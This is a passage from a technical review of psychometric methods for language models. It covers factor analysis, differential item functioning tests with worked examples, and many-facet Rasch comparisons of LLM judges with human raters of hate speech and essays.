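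Overall similarity to the human data did not reliably indicate a similar factor structure. The researchers measured overall similarity with a single score that combined five measures, including how closely the distributions and correlations of the answers matched. MiniMax M3 had the highest score of any language model, but its loadings for engagement with change were no closer to the employees' than shuffled loadings were. A statistical simulation that used no language model, fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, scored slightly higher.

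Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried a formal invariance test but left it out of the audit because the three-factor models did not converge reliably. They suggest that a model may rate every subscale from one overall impression of a persona, such as "hardworking", or may repeat a number it gave early on. They have not tested either explanation. A simpler one may account for part of the result. The simulated employees vary less than real ones because they differ only in 11 facts and some random variation, which may not be enough to make someone high on one subscale and low on a related one.

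### Benchmark scores

Factor analysts have also treated models as examinees, using benchmarks in place of intelligence tests. They usually find that models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and named it artificial general ability.

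Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are largely a proxy for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks, and a model's parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then transformed the scores to allow for accuracy levelling off near its floor and ceiling, and added model size as a predictor of the factors. With these changes, he found three factors instead of a single dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

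His own results raise doubts about that conclusion. When he applied the transformation without controlling for model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, rather than the control for size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the strongest dimension still accounted for about half of the variance.

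Size and ability also need not be rival explanations. Larger models may score higher because their size makes them more able. Older children do better on reading tests, but that is no reason to think the tests measure age. Kearns is right that a factor analysis of benchmark scores alone can't establish what its main factor is, but this applies to his calling it size as much as to Ilić and Gignac's calling it ability.

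### Judges and experts on the same rubric

The most direct evidence about judges would come from fitting the paired model described in the previous section to expert and judge ratings of the same responses on the same criteria. A search of preprints and journal articles up to early December 2026 found no paired or multi-group factor analyses of this kind.

*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) has the closest design. Teachers and language models scored essays on several criteria for language and content, and the researchers calculated the correlations between criteria separately for teachers and models to see which criteria were most closely tied to the overall score. This is a sensible first step, but raw correlations depend on random error as well as on what the raters are assessing. The study averaged ten runs of each model, which removes much of the model's random error but none of the teachers'.

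Measurement error can greatly reduce the correlation between criteria. Suppose a teacher's marks for organisation and argument each have a reliability of 0.65 and correlate at 0.60. If the errors are independent, the correlation without them would be 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92. A judge with a reliability of 0.98 that distinguished the criteria as well as the teacher would show a correlation of 0.90. Someone comparing 0.90 with 0.60 might easily conclude that the judge had merged the criteria, when its marks were only less noisy. A factor model can separate the two explanations if it has several ratings for each criterion, such as repeated marks or marks on narrower sub-criteria.

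Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, report the best-known evidence that language-model judges merge criteria. They studied four models, now old, as judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The judges compared each answer with one from a reference model, scored it for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, and factor analysis did not separate them.

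Making an answer more complete should sometimes make it less concise, so correlations this high are suspicious. But Feuer and colleagues did not compare them with correlations from expert ratings of the same answers. Experts might have produced high correlations too, because good answers may tend to be good in most respects. The judges may also have let their general impression of an answer affect their ratings on every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures it in essay scoring against a baseline of trained human raters.

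Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five scores predicted the judge's own verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. The researchers see this unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric, but random variation in the verdicts would have the same effect. Repeated verdicts on the same answers would be needed to tell how much of the 90% is noise.

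Other studies compare model judges with people on more than one quality, though without a factor model. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 crowd workers and a Qwen judge rated the quality of the analogies in 90 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.66. The workers' ratings correlated only about half as strongly with the judge's scores for fluency and following instructions. The researchers conclude that people and judge "measure the same construct". This comparison is better evidence than the 0.66 correlation alone because it makes fluency an unlikely explanation for the agreement. But the 90 responses came from three experimental conditions that differed in analogy quality. Any other property that differed between the conditions in the same way, such as how explicitly a response introduces its analogy, could also have produced the correlation.

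Agreement can also vary widely between traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of 300 model responses with the average ratings of several judges. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a response was and only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The low correlation for deference could mean that people and judges understand it differently, or that people's ratings of it are very unreliable. A single average over all the traits would hide this low agreement.

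### What questionnaire results imply for judges

A model that fails an invariance test on a personality questionnaire could still be a good judge of essays. The questionnaire is about the model or a persona, and it is unclear whether the model has a trait for the answers to reflect. An essay exists independently of the judge, so its qualities can influence the ratings even if the judge has nothing like a personality. Questionnaire results also do not always extend to behaviour. In the study of 25 models, there was a gap between how the models described themselves and how they acted.

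Some failures would also matter less in a rating study. For example, if a judge's tendency to agree were equally strong for every essay, it would only raise the judge's intercepts, and an engineer could correct it by subtracting a constant.

The collapse of subscales in the Lithuanian data is more relevant. A judge that scores a whole rubric in one reply is doing something similar to a simulated employee answering 68 items at once. If the subscales collapsed because the model reused numbers or relied on one overall picture, the same could happen with a rubric. But an essay gives a judge far more to distinguish than an 11-fact profile does, so the audit is a good reason to test whether a judge separates its criteria, but weak evidence about what the test would find. A simple test would have the judge score each criterion in a separate conversation and check whether the correlations between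 criteria fall. Feuer and colleagues tried scoring criteria one at a time and found that the scores changed considerably while the ranking of the models they evaluated stayed the same. Even with a stable ranking, the criteria could become more distinct from one answer to the next.

### Can related models form a population?

Factor analysis of people usually assumes that respondents are drawn independently from some population. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a language model should count as one individual or as a whole population of possible respondents, and note that researchers have done both. If GPT-4 answers a questionnaire as a hundred different personas, the responses are evidence of how GPT-4 portrays people, but they are still a sample of one model.

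Another problem with collections of different models is that many entries on a public leaderboard are closely related, because developers often build new models by modifying existing ones. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591 after removing those they considered redundant. Kearns kept nearly all of his models, which came from a leaderboard with 64 distinct architectures. If his 4,395 models formed 64 families of equal size, and half of the variance in scores lay between families, the average score would be only about as precise as one from 126 independent models.

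Related models aren't always alike, though. Plisiecki and colleagues found GPT-5.4 near the middle of their main component and GPT-5.4-Pro at one extreme. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 were about as far apart. One model per company may therefore not be enough. It seems better to estimate how similar related models are on the measure being studied, and to repeat the analysis leaving out whole families.

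Even if the models were independent, it would be unclear what population they represented. Companies decide which models to train and release, and the set of available models changes every few weeks. The finding that a component accounts for 47.1% of the variance applies to those 50 models under those prompts. The same analysis of next year's models could give a quite different figure, and a confidence interval does not account for that possibility.

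None of this prevents an invariance test of a particular judge, since the rows are essays and a single model is enough. It matters for claims about language models as judges in general, and for panels of judges. Suppose ten judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.6 because they come from similar training. Averaging their ratings reduces the error variance to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64% of a single judge's, while averaging just two independent judges would reduce it to 50%. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it below 60%. When ten such judges agree, they may therefore just be making the same mistake.

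## How can differential item functioning show that a criterion means something else to the model?

An invariance test looks at a whole rubric. Companies that produce exams often have a narrower worry, such as whether one maths question is harder for girls than for boys who are equally good at maths. A question like that shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF. Formally, item j is free of DIF if

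P(X_j | ξ, G) = P(X_j | ξ)

This is the earlier invariance condition applied to the score X_j on a single item, where ξ is again the latent variable and G is the group.

The comparison must be between equally able pupils because girls and boys may differ in average ability, in which case their scores would differ even on a fair question. Psychometricians call a difference in ability *impact*, and Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, insist on distinguishing it from DIF.

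When the idea is applied to ratings, the response replaces the test-taker, the criterion replaces the item, and the kind of rater replaces the group. A criterion shows DIF if the judge and the experts tend to rate it differently for responses at the same level of the latent variable. This is usually called *differential rater functioning*, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) looks for it in ratings of hate speech. Since both sides rate the same responses, there can be no impact (a true difference between groups in the latent variable).

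### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Take a yes/no criterion, and let G be 0 for an expert and 1 for the judge. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, use a model that amounts to

log odds of a yes = d + aξ + δG + γξG

where d and a are the experts' intercept and loading. If γ is zero and δ is not, the DIF is *uniform*, and the judge's odds of a yes are exp(δ) times the experts' odds at every level of ξ. If γ is not zero, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the size of the gap depends on the response.

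Uniform DIF may only mean that the judge responds to the same property as the experts but gives a yes at a lower level of it. Non-uniform DIF with a shallower slope for the judge is more worrying, because the judge's ratings on that criterion then depend less on the latent variable. The judge might be responding to some other property, but extra random error in its ratings would also flatten the slope.

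### Three ways to test for it

Imagine that human experts and a model judge check 300 chatbot answers against a rubric for harmful content. One yes/no criterion is "gives dangerous medical advice", and each side gives one verdict on it per answer. A separate panel has rated the answers on the other criteria, and an analyst uses those ratings to sort the answers into three strata of 100.

| Harmfulness on other criteria | Flagged by experts | Flagged by judge | Odds ratio |
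|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Medium | 30 | 50 | 2.33 |
| High | 60 | 78 | 2.36 |

The *Mantel-Haenszel procedure* combines the strata into one odds ratio:

Σ (judge yes × expert no / n) / Σ (judge no × expert yes / n)

Here n is the number of verdicts in a stratum. It is 200 in all three strata, so it cancels, leaving (20 × 90 + 50 × 70 + 78 × 40) / (80 × 10 + 50 × 30 + 22 × 60), or about 2.33. At a given level of harmfulness, the judge's odds of flagging an answer are more than twice the experts'.

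ETS, the American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by 2.35 to put it on the delta scale. The sign shows which group the item favours. In the example, the absolute value is 1.98. Under the ETS rules in *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), DIF is negligible if the absolute value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, and large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. The standard error here is about 0.45 by the standard formula, so 1.98 is significantly above 1 and the criterion counts as having large DIF.

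The odds ratio barely changes across the strata, which suggests uniform DIF, but the gap in flagging rates is 10 percentage points in the low stratum and 20 in the medium one. Anyone who uses the flags will care more about that gap than about the odds ratio.

Mantel-Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF because odds ratios above and below 1 can nearly cancel when pooled. If the judge had flagged 20, 30 and 42 answers, the odds ratios would have been 2.25, 1 and 0.48. The pooled value would have been 0.87, or 0.31 on the delta scale, which ETS would call negligible. Yet the judge's log odds of flagging would have risen less than half as steeply as the experts'.

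*Logistic regression* would detect this. It uses the equation above with an observed score in place of ξ, and tests δ and γ separately. With these counts, the estimate of the interaction term γ is about three standard errors from zero. Analysts usually also require a minimum effect size.

The third method uses item response theory (IRT) to estimate ξ from the ratings instead of using an observed score. The analyst fits the model twice, first with the criterion's intercept and loading equal for experts and judge, then with both free to differ. If there is no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. For example, a rise from −2,410 to −2,404 gives a value of 12, and a value at least that large would occur only about 0.25% of the time without DIF.

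Many rubrics use grades instead of yes or no. For these, an IRT model can let the difference between judge and experts vary from one grade threshold to the next. This would reveal, for example, a judge that gives 2s, 3s and 4s much as experts do but hardly ever gives a 5. A simpler measure is the gap in average grade between matched groups, divided by the standard deviation of the grades. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), a study of questions from American school tests, classifies a significant gap of 0.25 or more as large.

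### When the same response appears twice

The standard error of 0.45 was calculated as if the 600 verdicts in the example were independent, but they are 300 pairs. Suppose 80 answers were flagged by both the judge and the experts. The judge alone then flagged 68, and the experts alone flagged 20. Only these 88 answers can show which side flags more. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no data, gives (68 − 20)² / (68 + 20), or 26.2. A Mantel-Haenszel test that ignores the pairing gives about 20, so the ordinary analysis understates the evidence here.

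The paired odds ratio also differs, at 68/20, or 3.4. Odds ratios tend to move away from 1 as matching becomes finer, and the pairs match each answer with itself. This figure therefore isn't comparable with the ETS thresholds, which ETS designed for groups matched on a score.

McNemar's test on one criterion cannot show whether a judge is lenient or harsh on that criterion in particular or flags more of everything. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to compare whether language models give valid answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English. It explicitly does not treat the results as conventional DIF, because the tests do not adjust for a latent trait. For a rubric, the analyst could test whether the paired gap on one criterion is larger than the gaps on the others.

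Dependence between ratings can also make a result look too certain. If a judge rates 300 responses five times and gives each response the same verdict every time, the 1,500 verdicts contain no more information than 300. The same problem occurs, less severely, when several experts rate the same response. Standard errors should therefore be clustered by response. Clustering this way accounts only for uncertainty about the responses, so a study with three experts still provides little evidence about experts in general.

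Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, encountered this problem with chatbots as test-takers. They gave a chemistry test and a university entrance exam to six chatbots, 20 times each, and compared the 120 sets of answers with students' answers. Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions that were poor measures of overall ability. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false flags on both tests.

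This check is sensible, and anyone with enough experts could repeat it by comparing one half of the panel with the other. But it can't show how many false flags come from treating 20 runs of one chatbot as separate people, because those runs, unlike randomly chosen students, aren't independent of each other.

Like the independent-groups invariance test, a DIF test doesn't measure how closely the experts' and the judge's ratings of the same response match. Suppose the experts and the judge each flag 30 of the 100 answers in the medium stratum. Their rates are equal, so there is no sign of DIF, whether they flagged the same 30 answers or had only nine in common, the average overlap if both flagged at random. With only nine in common, the criterion could easily mean something different to the judge, and no DIF statistic would show it. An analyst should always check how often the two sides flag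 the same responses within a stratum.

### Matching depends on the other criteria

In the example, a separate panel sorted the answers. Most DIF analyses have no such panel, so they match on the total score from the test itself, or on the *rest score*, which leaves out the item under study. This is circular, because finding the items with DIF requires a fair matching score, and building one requires knowing which items have DIF.

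With ratings, matching each side on its own totals can hide a large difference between the judge and the experts. Suppose a rubric has five criteria scored from 1 to 5, and the judge always gives one point more than the experts. An essay with 2s from the experts gets 3s from the judge, for totals of 10 and 15. Matching on totals compares the judge's marks for this essay with the experts' marks for better essays, those they gave a total of 15. Both sets of marks average 3 per criterion, so no criterion shows DIF. A judge that scored every criterion by length could avoid showing DIF in much the same way.

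In the model for uniform DIF, adding a constant c to the judge's latent values and subtracting a_j × c from its δ on each criterion leaves every predicted rating unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that with at least three items this shift is the only ambiguity in their model, but that no amount of data can resolve it without a further assumption.

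Analysts usually assume that certain items, called *anchors*, are free of DIF. Wallin and Huang use five items with equal loadings to show what happens when an analyst picks the wrong anchor. Here are their numbers as if they came from a rubric, with a third solution added.

| Criterion | Judge minus experts, in log odds | With criterion 5 as anchor | With differences that sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
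| 1 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.52 |

All three columns fit the ratings equally well if the judge's latent mean is free to vary. With criterion 5, the worst one, as the anchor, the three sound criteria appear to have large DIF and criterion 5 appears to have none. Only the differences between criteria are the same in all three columns. For example, criterion 5 is always 0.80 above criterion 1.

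When the model and the experts rate the same responses, the analyst can settle this by setting the two latent means equal, as in the factor model, or by sorting the responses into common strata, as in the medical example. The last column is still useful to an engineer who wants to correct the judge's average leniency of 0.28 before looking for criteria that stand out.

Analysts without common strata have to choose anchors by content or from the data. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) does both for an exam with strong evidence of DIF between two groups of students. Item 10 was a natural anchor based on the questions' content. The data-based method selected item 12 because it gave the most uneven pattern of differences, with a few large and many small.

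Another approach, *purification*, starts with every item in the matching score, removes those that show DIF, and tests again. ETS does this once, while other versions repeat it until the set of anchors stops changing. In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) found in simulations that purification does not always make the results more accurate. If the first matching score is badly contaminated, purification may remove sound items and keep faulty ones. Chen and colleagues add that the p-values from the last round can be misleading, because they don't account for the uncertainty in choosing the anchors.

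Their own method needs no anchors. It chooses the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. When all loadings are equal, this sets the median effect to zero, which recovers the first column of the table. The method is sure to work if more than half of the items are free of DIF, or more than two-thirds if the largest loading is twice the smallest.

A 40-question exam may well have enough items free of DIF for this method to work. A rubric with four criteria needs at least three, and if the judge is equally harsh on two of the four, the method has no unique answer. Short rubrics also make matching crude, because with four yes/no criteria the rest score can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. For most rubrics, it seems better to pay for a separate panel than to rely on a clever way of choosing anchors.

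### Finding out what a flag means

An item can be correctly flagged for DIF without being faulty. Zieky gives the example of a maths test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Pupils with equal total scores are roughly equal in algebra, but if one group is better at geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them.

Maeda and Lu found signs of this. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and maths test questions, then looked for the words that influenced the predictions. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups of pupils were compared. Some influential words, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. Many others, such as "summarize" and "equation", came from small parts of the curriculum that the tests were meant to cover. Words that predicted an advantage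 for girls tended to appear in writing tasks, perhaps because girls write better than boys with the same total score. Deleting those questions would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

This explanation applies only partly to ratings. If the model's and the experts' verdicts are compared within the same strata of the same answers, neither side has more medical answers, so an uneven mix of topics can't cause the DIF. An uneven mix could cause it if the analyst matched on each side's own totals, because the two sides' strata would then contain different answers.

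Even very common DIF can be hard to explain, as a cross-lingual study shows. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. It used MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, in 11 languages, and part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, in seven. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed DIF compared with the English version. The MGSM rate was highest for Swahili and Telugu, at 63%.

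The percentages exclude the anchors, the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages in the same data. If all 63 MGSM anchors are free of DIF, the average over the whole benchmark is about 36%. The models were also fairly small, with under 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might perform better in Swahili.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions, which may be right for some of them. But a model that reads Swahili badly will find a maths problem with a long story disproportionately hard even in a perfect translation, because it demands more Swahili than a problem with a single short sentence. This is the geometry problem again, with reading ability as the neglected skill.

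Chance is unlikely to explain rates that high, but it could account for many of the flags in a smaller study. The testing organisation ACT warns in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. On a rubric with 20 criteria and no real DIF, tests at the 5% level would flag one criterion on average.

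An analyst might trace a gap to particular responses by splitting a stratum according to a feature of the answers. In the medium stratum of the medical example, the experts flagged 30 answers and the judge flagged 50. Suppose half of the answers mention a drug dose. The experts flagged 15 answers in each half, while the judge flagged 35 of those with a dose and 15 of those without. The odds ratio is 5.4 for answers that mention a dose and 1 for the rest.

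A judge with a lower bar for dangerous advice should have flagged more answers in both halves. This pattern suggests that the judge treats the mention of a dose as a sign of danger. Wallin and Huang describe tree-based methods that search recorded features for splits like this one, though the significance tests must then account for the number of splits tried. Answers with doses may also differ from the others in other ways, such as being more specific, so the split doesn't prove that the dose itself causes the flags. The experts should also reread the extra answers the judge flagged, since some may contain dangerous doses that the experts missed.

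## What do rater models find when people and language models score the same material?

A DIF test compares raters on one criterion at a time. A rater model estimates the effects of scripts, criteria and examiners together. Exam boards use it because each script goes to only a few examiners, and some mark harder than others. Several researchers have now used the same model to compare language models with people. When such a study finds a difference, the language model may be assessing something other than what people assess, using the rating scale differently, or only producing noisy ratings.

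### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model* describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring points on a scale, such as 3 and 4:

log (P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of a rating of k, θ is the response's level on the latent variable, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to point k. The last four are in *logits*, the units of log odds. Suppose a comment has a θ of 1, a yes/no criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has a 62% chance of saying yes, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 has a 50% chance.

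In this equation, a severe rater gives lower ratings. For essays that means harsh marking, but for hate speech it means being reluctant to call a comment hateful. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a larger severity value means a more lenient rater, so the language model, which has the largest value, is the most lenient.

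The equation has no loadings. It assumes that every rater's log odds rise equally steeply with θ, which is roughly what a test of metric invariance would check, and that raters differ only in overall severity. To relax the second assumption, an analyst can subtract another term, μ, for each pairing of a rater and a criterion. A μ of 0.4 means that the rater is 0.4 logits more severe on that criterion than on the rubric as a whole. Adding these terms turns the model into a test of differential rater functioning. The same kind of term can show whether a rater treats some responses differently, such as comments about a particular religion.

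These terms detect only uniform DIF, because each one shifts a rater's log odds by the same amount at every level of θ. If a judge responds to θ less steeply than people do, the difference shows up as poor fit. The usual measure is the *infit mean square*, which divides a rater's squared deviations from the expected ratings by the amount the model predicts. Its expected value is 1. Higher values indicate erratic ratings, and lower values indicate overly predictable ones. Infit alone can't show whether a judge with a high value is noisy or consistently follows another property.

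Other evidence can help, because the possible explanations for a gap between a judge and people make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | A simple correction to the judge's ratings, such as adding a constant, removes the gap |
| Random noise | The gap changes when the judge rates the same response again, and averaging shrinks it |
| Different construct | The gap survives both, and the responses that produce it have something in common |

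### Criteria and targets in hate speech ratings

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items. The items range from sentiment and respect to insult, dehumanisation, and calls for violence and genocide, and include a direct question about whether the comment is hate speech. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same items for 5,990 of the comments.

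The researchers first fitted the Rasch model separately to the language models' ratings and the people's ratings. The two sets of comment scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.916, so people and models put the comments in nearly the same order. But the comments range from supportive to genocidal, and even a rough sense of hostility would produce a high correlation on such varied material.

They then fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated how each model departed from them. These values serve as the reference, as the separate panel did in the medical example, so they didn't need to choose anchors. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had a severity of −0.76, which means its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 2.1 times those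 of a rater at zero. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily, and so were closer to people (a correlation of 0.52).

A constant could correct that overall difference, but not the differences between items. Of the 90 model-by-item terms, 30 were significant at p < 0.1, where about nine would be expected by chance. These terms rest on only 70 comments, but a joint test of all 90 makes chance a very unlikely explanation, and the pattern is consistent. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the direct question about hate speech than their other ratings predicted, and most were less likely than predicted to endorse the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

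On the direct question, the average quadratic weighted kappa between a model and the median human answer was 0.700, the lowest for any item. Yet the models agreed with each other very well (a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.861), and better than people did (0.662). Noise is a poor explanation for this result, because random errors would have reduced the agreement among the models too.

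To explain the gaps, Sachdeva and Boudol read the comments where they were largest. One comment swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another describes violence against disabled people. Eight models and a similar share of people said it called for violence, but 75% of people also said it called for genocide, compared with only one model. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe items more literally than people do, but call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group.

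If that is right, the models and the people are assessing partly different things on these items, though the people aren't necessarily right. The models may have followed the questionnaire more faithfully on the genocide item, which asks whether a comment calls for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people". Some people may have said yes because the comment was so repellent in general. On the direct question, the models' apparent rule is a proxy, since someone can use negative language near the name of a group without attacking the group. Reading the most extreme comments can suggest such a rule but not establish it.

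The thresholds should rise from one scale point to the next, so that strong agreement takes a more hateful comment than agreement does. They did not rise in this way for the models' ratings of dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the models agreed well with each other on violence (an alpha of 0.758). The five answers therefore did not work as five distinct steps. This isn't evidence that models differ from people, because the researchers had to merge the human answers to the same three items into yes and no to make the human scale work.

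Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the models treated comments about different groups differently, this time with all 5,990 comments. Of the 126 terms that each paired a model with a target group, 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scores predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to give lower ratings than predicted, while the less capable ones tended to give higher ratings.

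These results are hard to interpret because the human scores are the baseline. If people underrate hostility towards Muslims, language models without that bias will appear to overrate it. This version of the rater model also leaves out differences between items, and the target terms may pick up some of them. For example, if a language model tends not to answer yes to the genocide item, this hardly affects its ratings of mild comments, where nearly everyone answers no, but it lowers its ratings of extreme ones. The language model would then appear to rate comments more leniently when they target a group that attracts more extreme comments.

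A model's severity also depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers kept the comments the same but reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, most models became less likely to flag the comments as hateful. The change was significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

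Differences between criteria also appear in essay scoring. In *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on English essays but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. These differences offset each other in the total but would give a student the wrong idea of what to work on. Without information about which essays produced the gaps, we can't rule out that the model and the expert simply differed in strictness on the two criteria.

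### Harsh and lenient essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports the largest study of severity. Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a collection in which two trained people scored every essay. Each model scored each essay three times. The models include several versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, all older than the current flagships.

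On the Brazilian essays, each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it on a 1,000-point scale.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
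| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

On the English essays, the spread among the judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the two trained people's averages differed by at most 1%. The range of 11 judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

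Trained human raters do not always agree closely. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, compared ten language models with two certified examiners on 120 short texts written in Chinese by 30 American students. The two examiners differed in severity by 0.61 logits on overall scores, about twice the 0.3 that the researchers treat as negligible. Gemini 2.0, the harshest model, was 1.45 logits more severe than the stricter examiner.

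When the raters scored separate criteria, both examiners were more lenient on average than all ten models. Other studies found the opposite. In *AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing*, Han and Zheng (2026) found that a customised version of ChatGPT generally gave higher marks than four people did on 97 assignments. The language model that scored teachers' answers was also more lenient than the people. Language models don't seem to be harsh or lenient in general. In *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, the journal version of the study of Chinese texts, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) decline to rank even their own ten models because the sample is so small.

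The rubric is one reason for the conflict. Sunkavalli asked the judges for a single overall score on some of the Brazilian essays, instead of five separate ones. This changed severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Severity changed by a similar amount (−0.84 to +0.42) between the Brazilian and the English essays in an exploratory analysis of differential functioning, which flagged 5 of 11 judges. The cause of those shifts is unclear, because the two collections differ in language, genre, scale and human raters. But the rubric experiment used the same essays in the same language, so it is good evidence that severity depends on both the judge and its instructions. Rewording the rubric left the judges' order of severity almost unchanged in Portuguese (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89), but changed it much more in English (0.56).

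A new version of a model judge can also score differently from the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed by more than chance would explain in every pair. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. The other three changes were between 19 and 71 points. Sunkavalli used the models through Amazon's platform, so a change in how Amazon ran them could have contributed.

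Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs of model versions, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift and kappa would stay the same. This alone does not show that the new versions measure something else, because quadratic weighted kappa also falls when one rater's scores are all lower. The correlations are more informative. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 while the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53. Between the two Nova models, kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.33 and the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.50. Most of the change in these two pairs therefore seems to come from a different use of the scale. A school that switched versions mid-year would still see its pupils' scores suddenly fall or rise, even if their writing had not changed. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would reveal a change as large as those in four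 of the five pairs at least 86% of the time.

The gap between judges and people may also depend on how good the essay is. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include many that a person happened to underrate, and any second rater would tend to score those higher. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one trained person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. On two of the four sets, the judges still favoured weak essays and penalised strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and a fourth, of long narratives, showed the reverse. Subtracting a constant therefore does not always correct a judge's scale.

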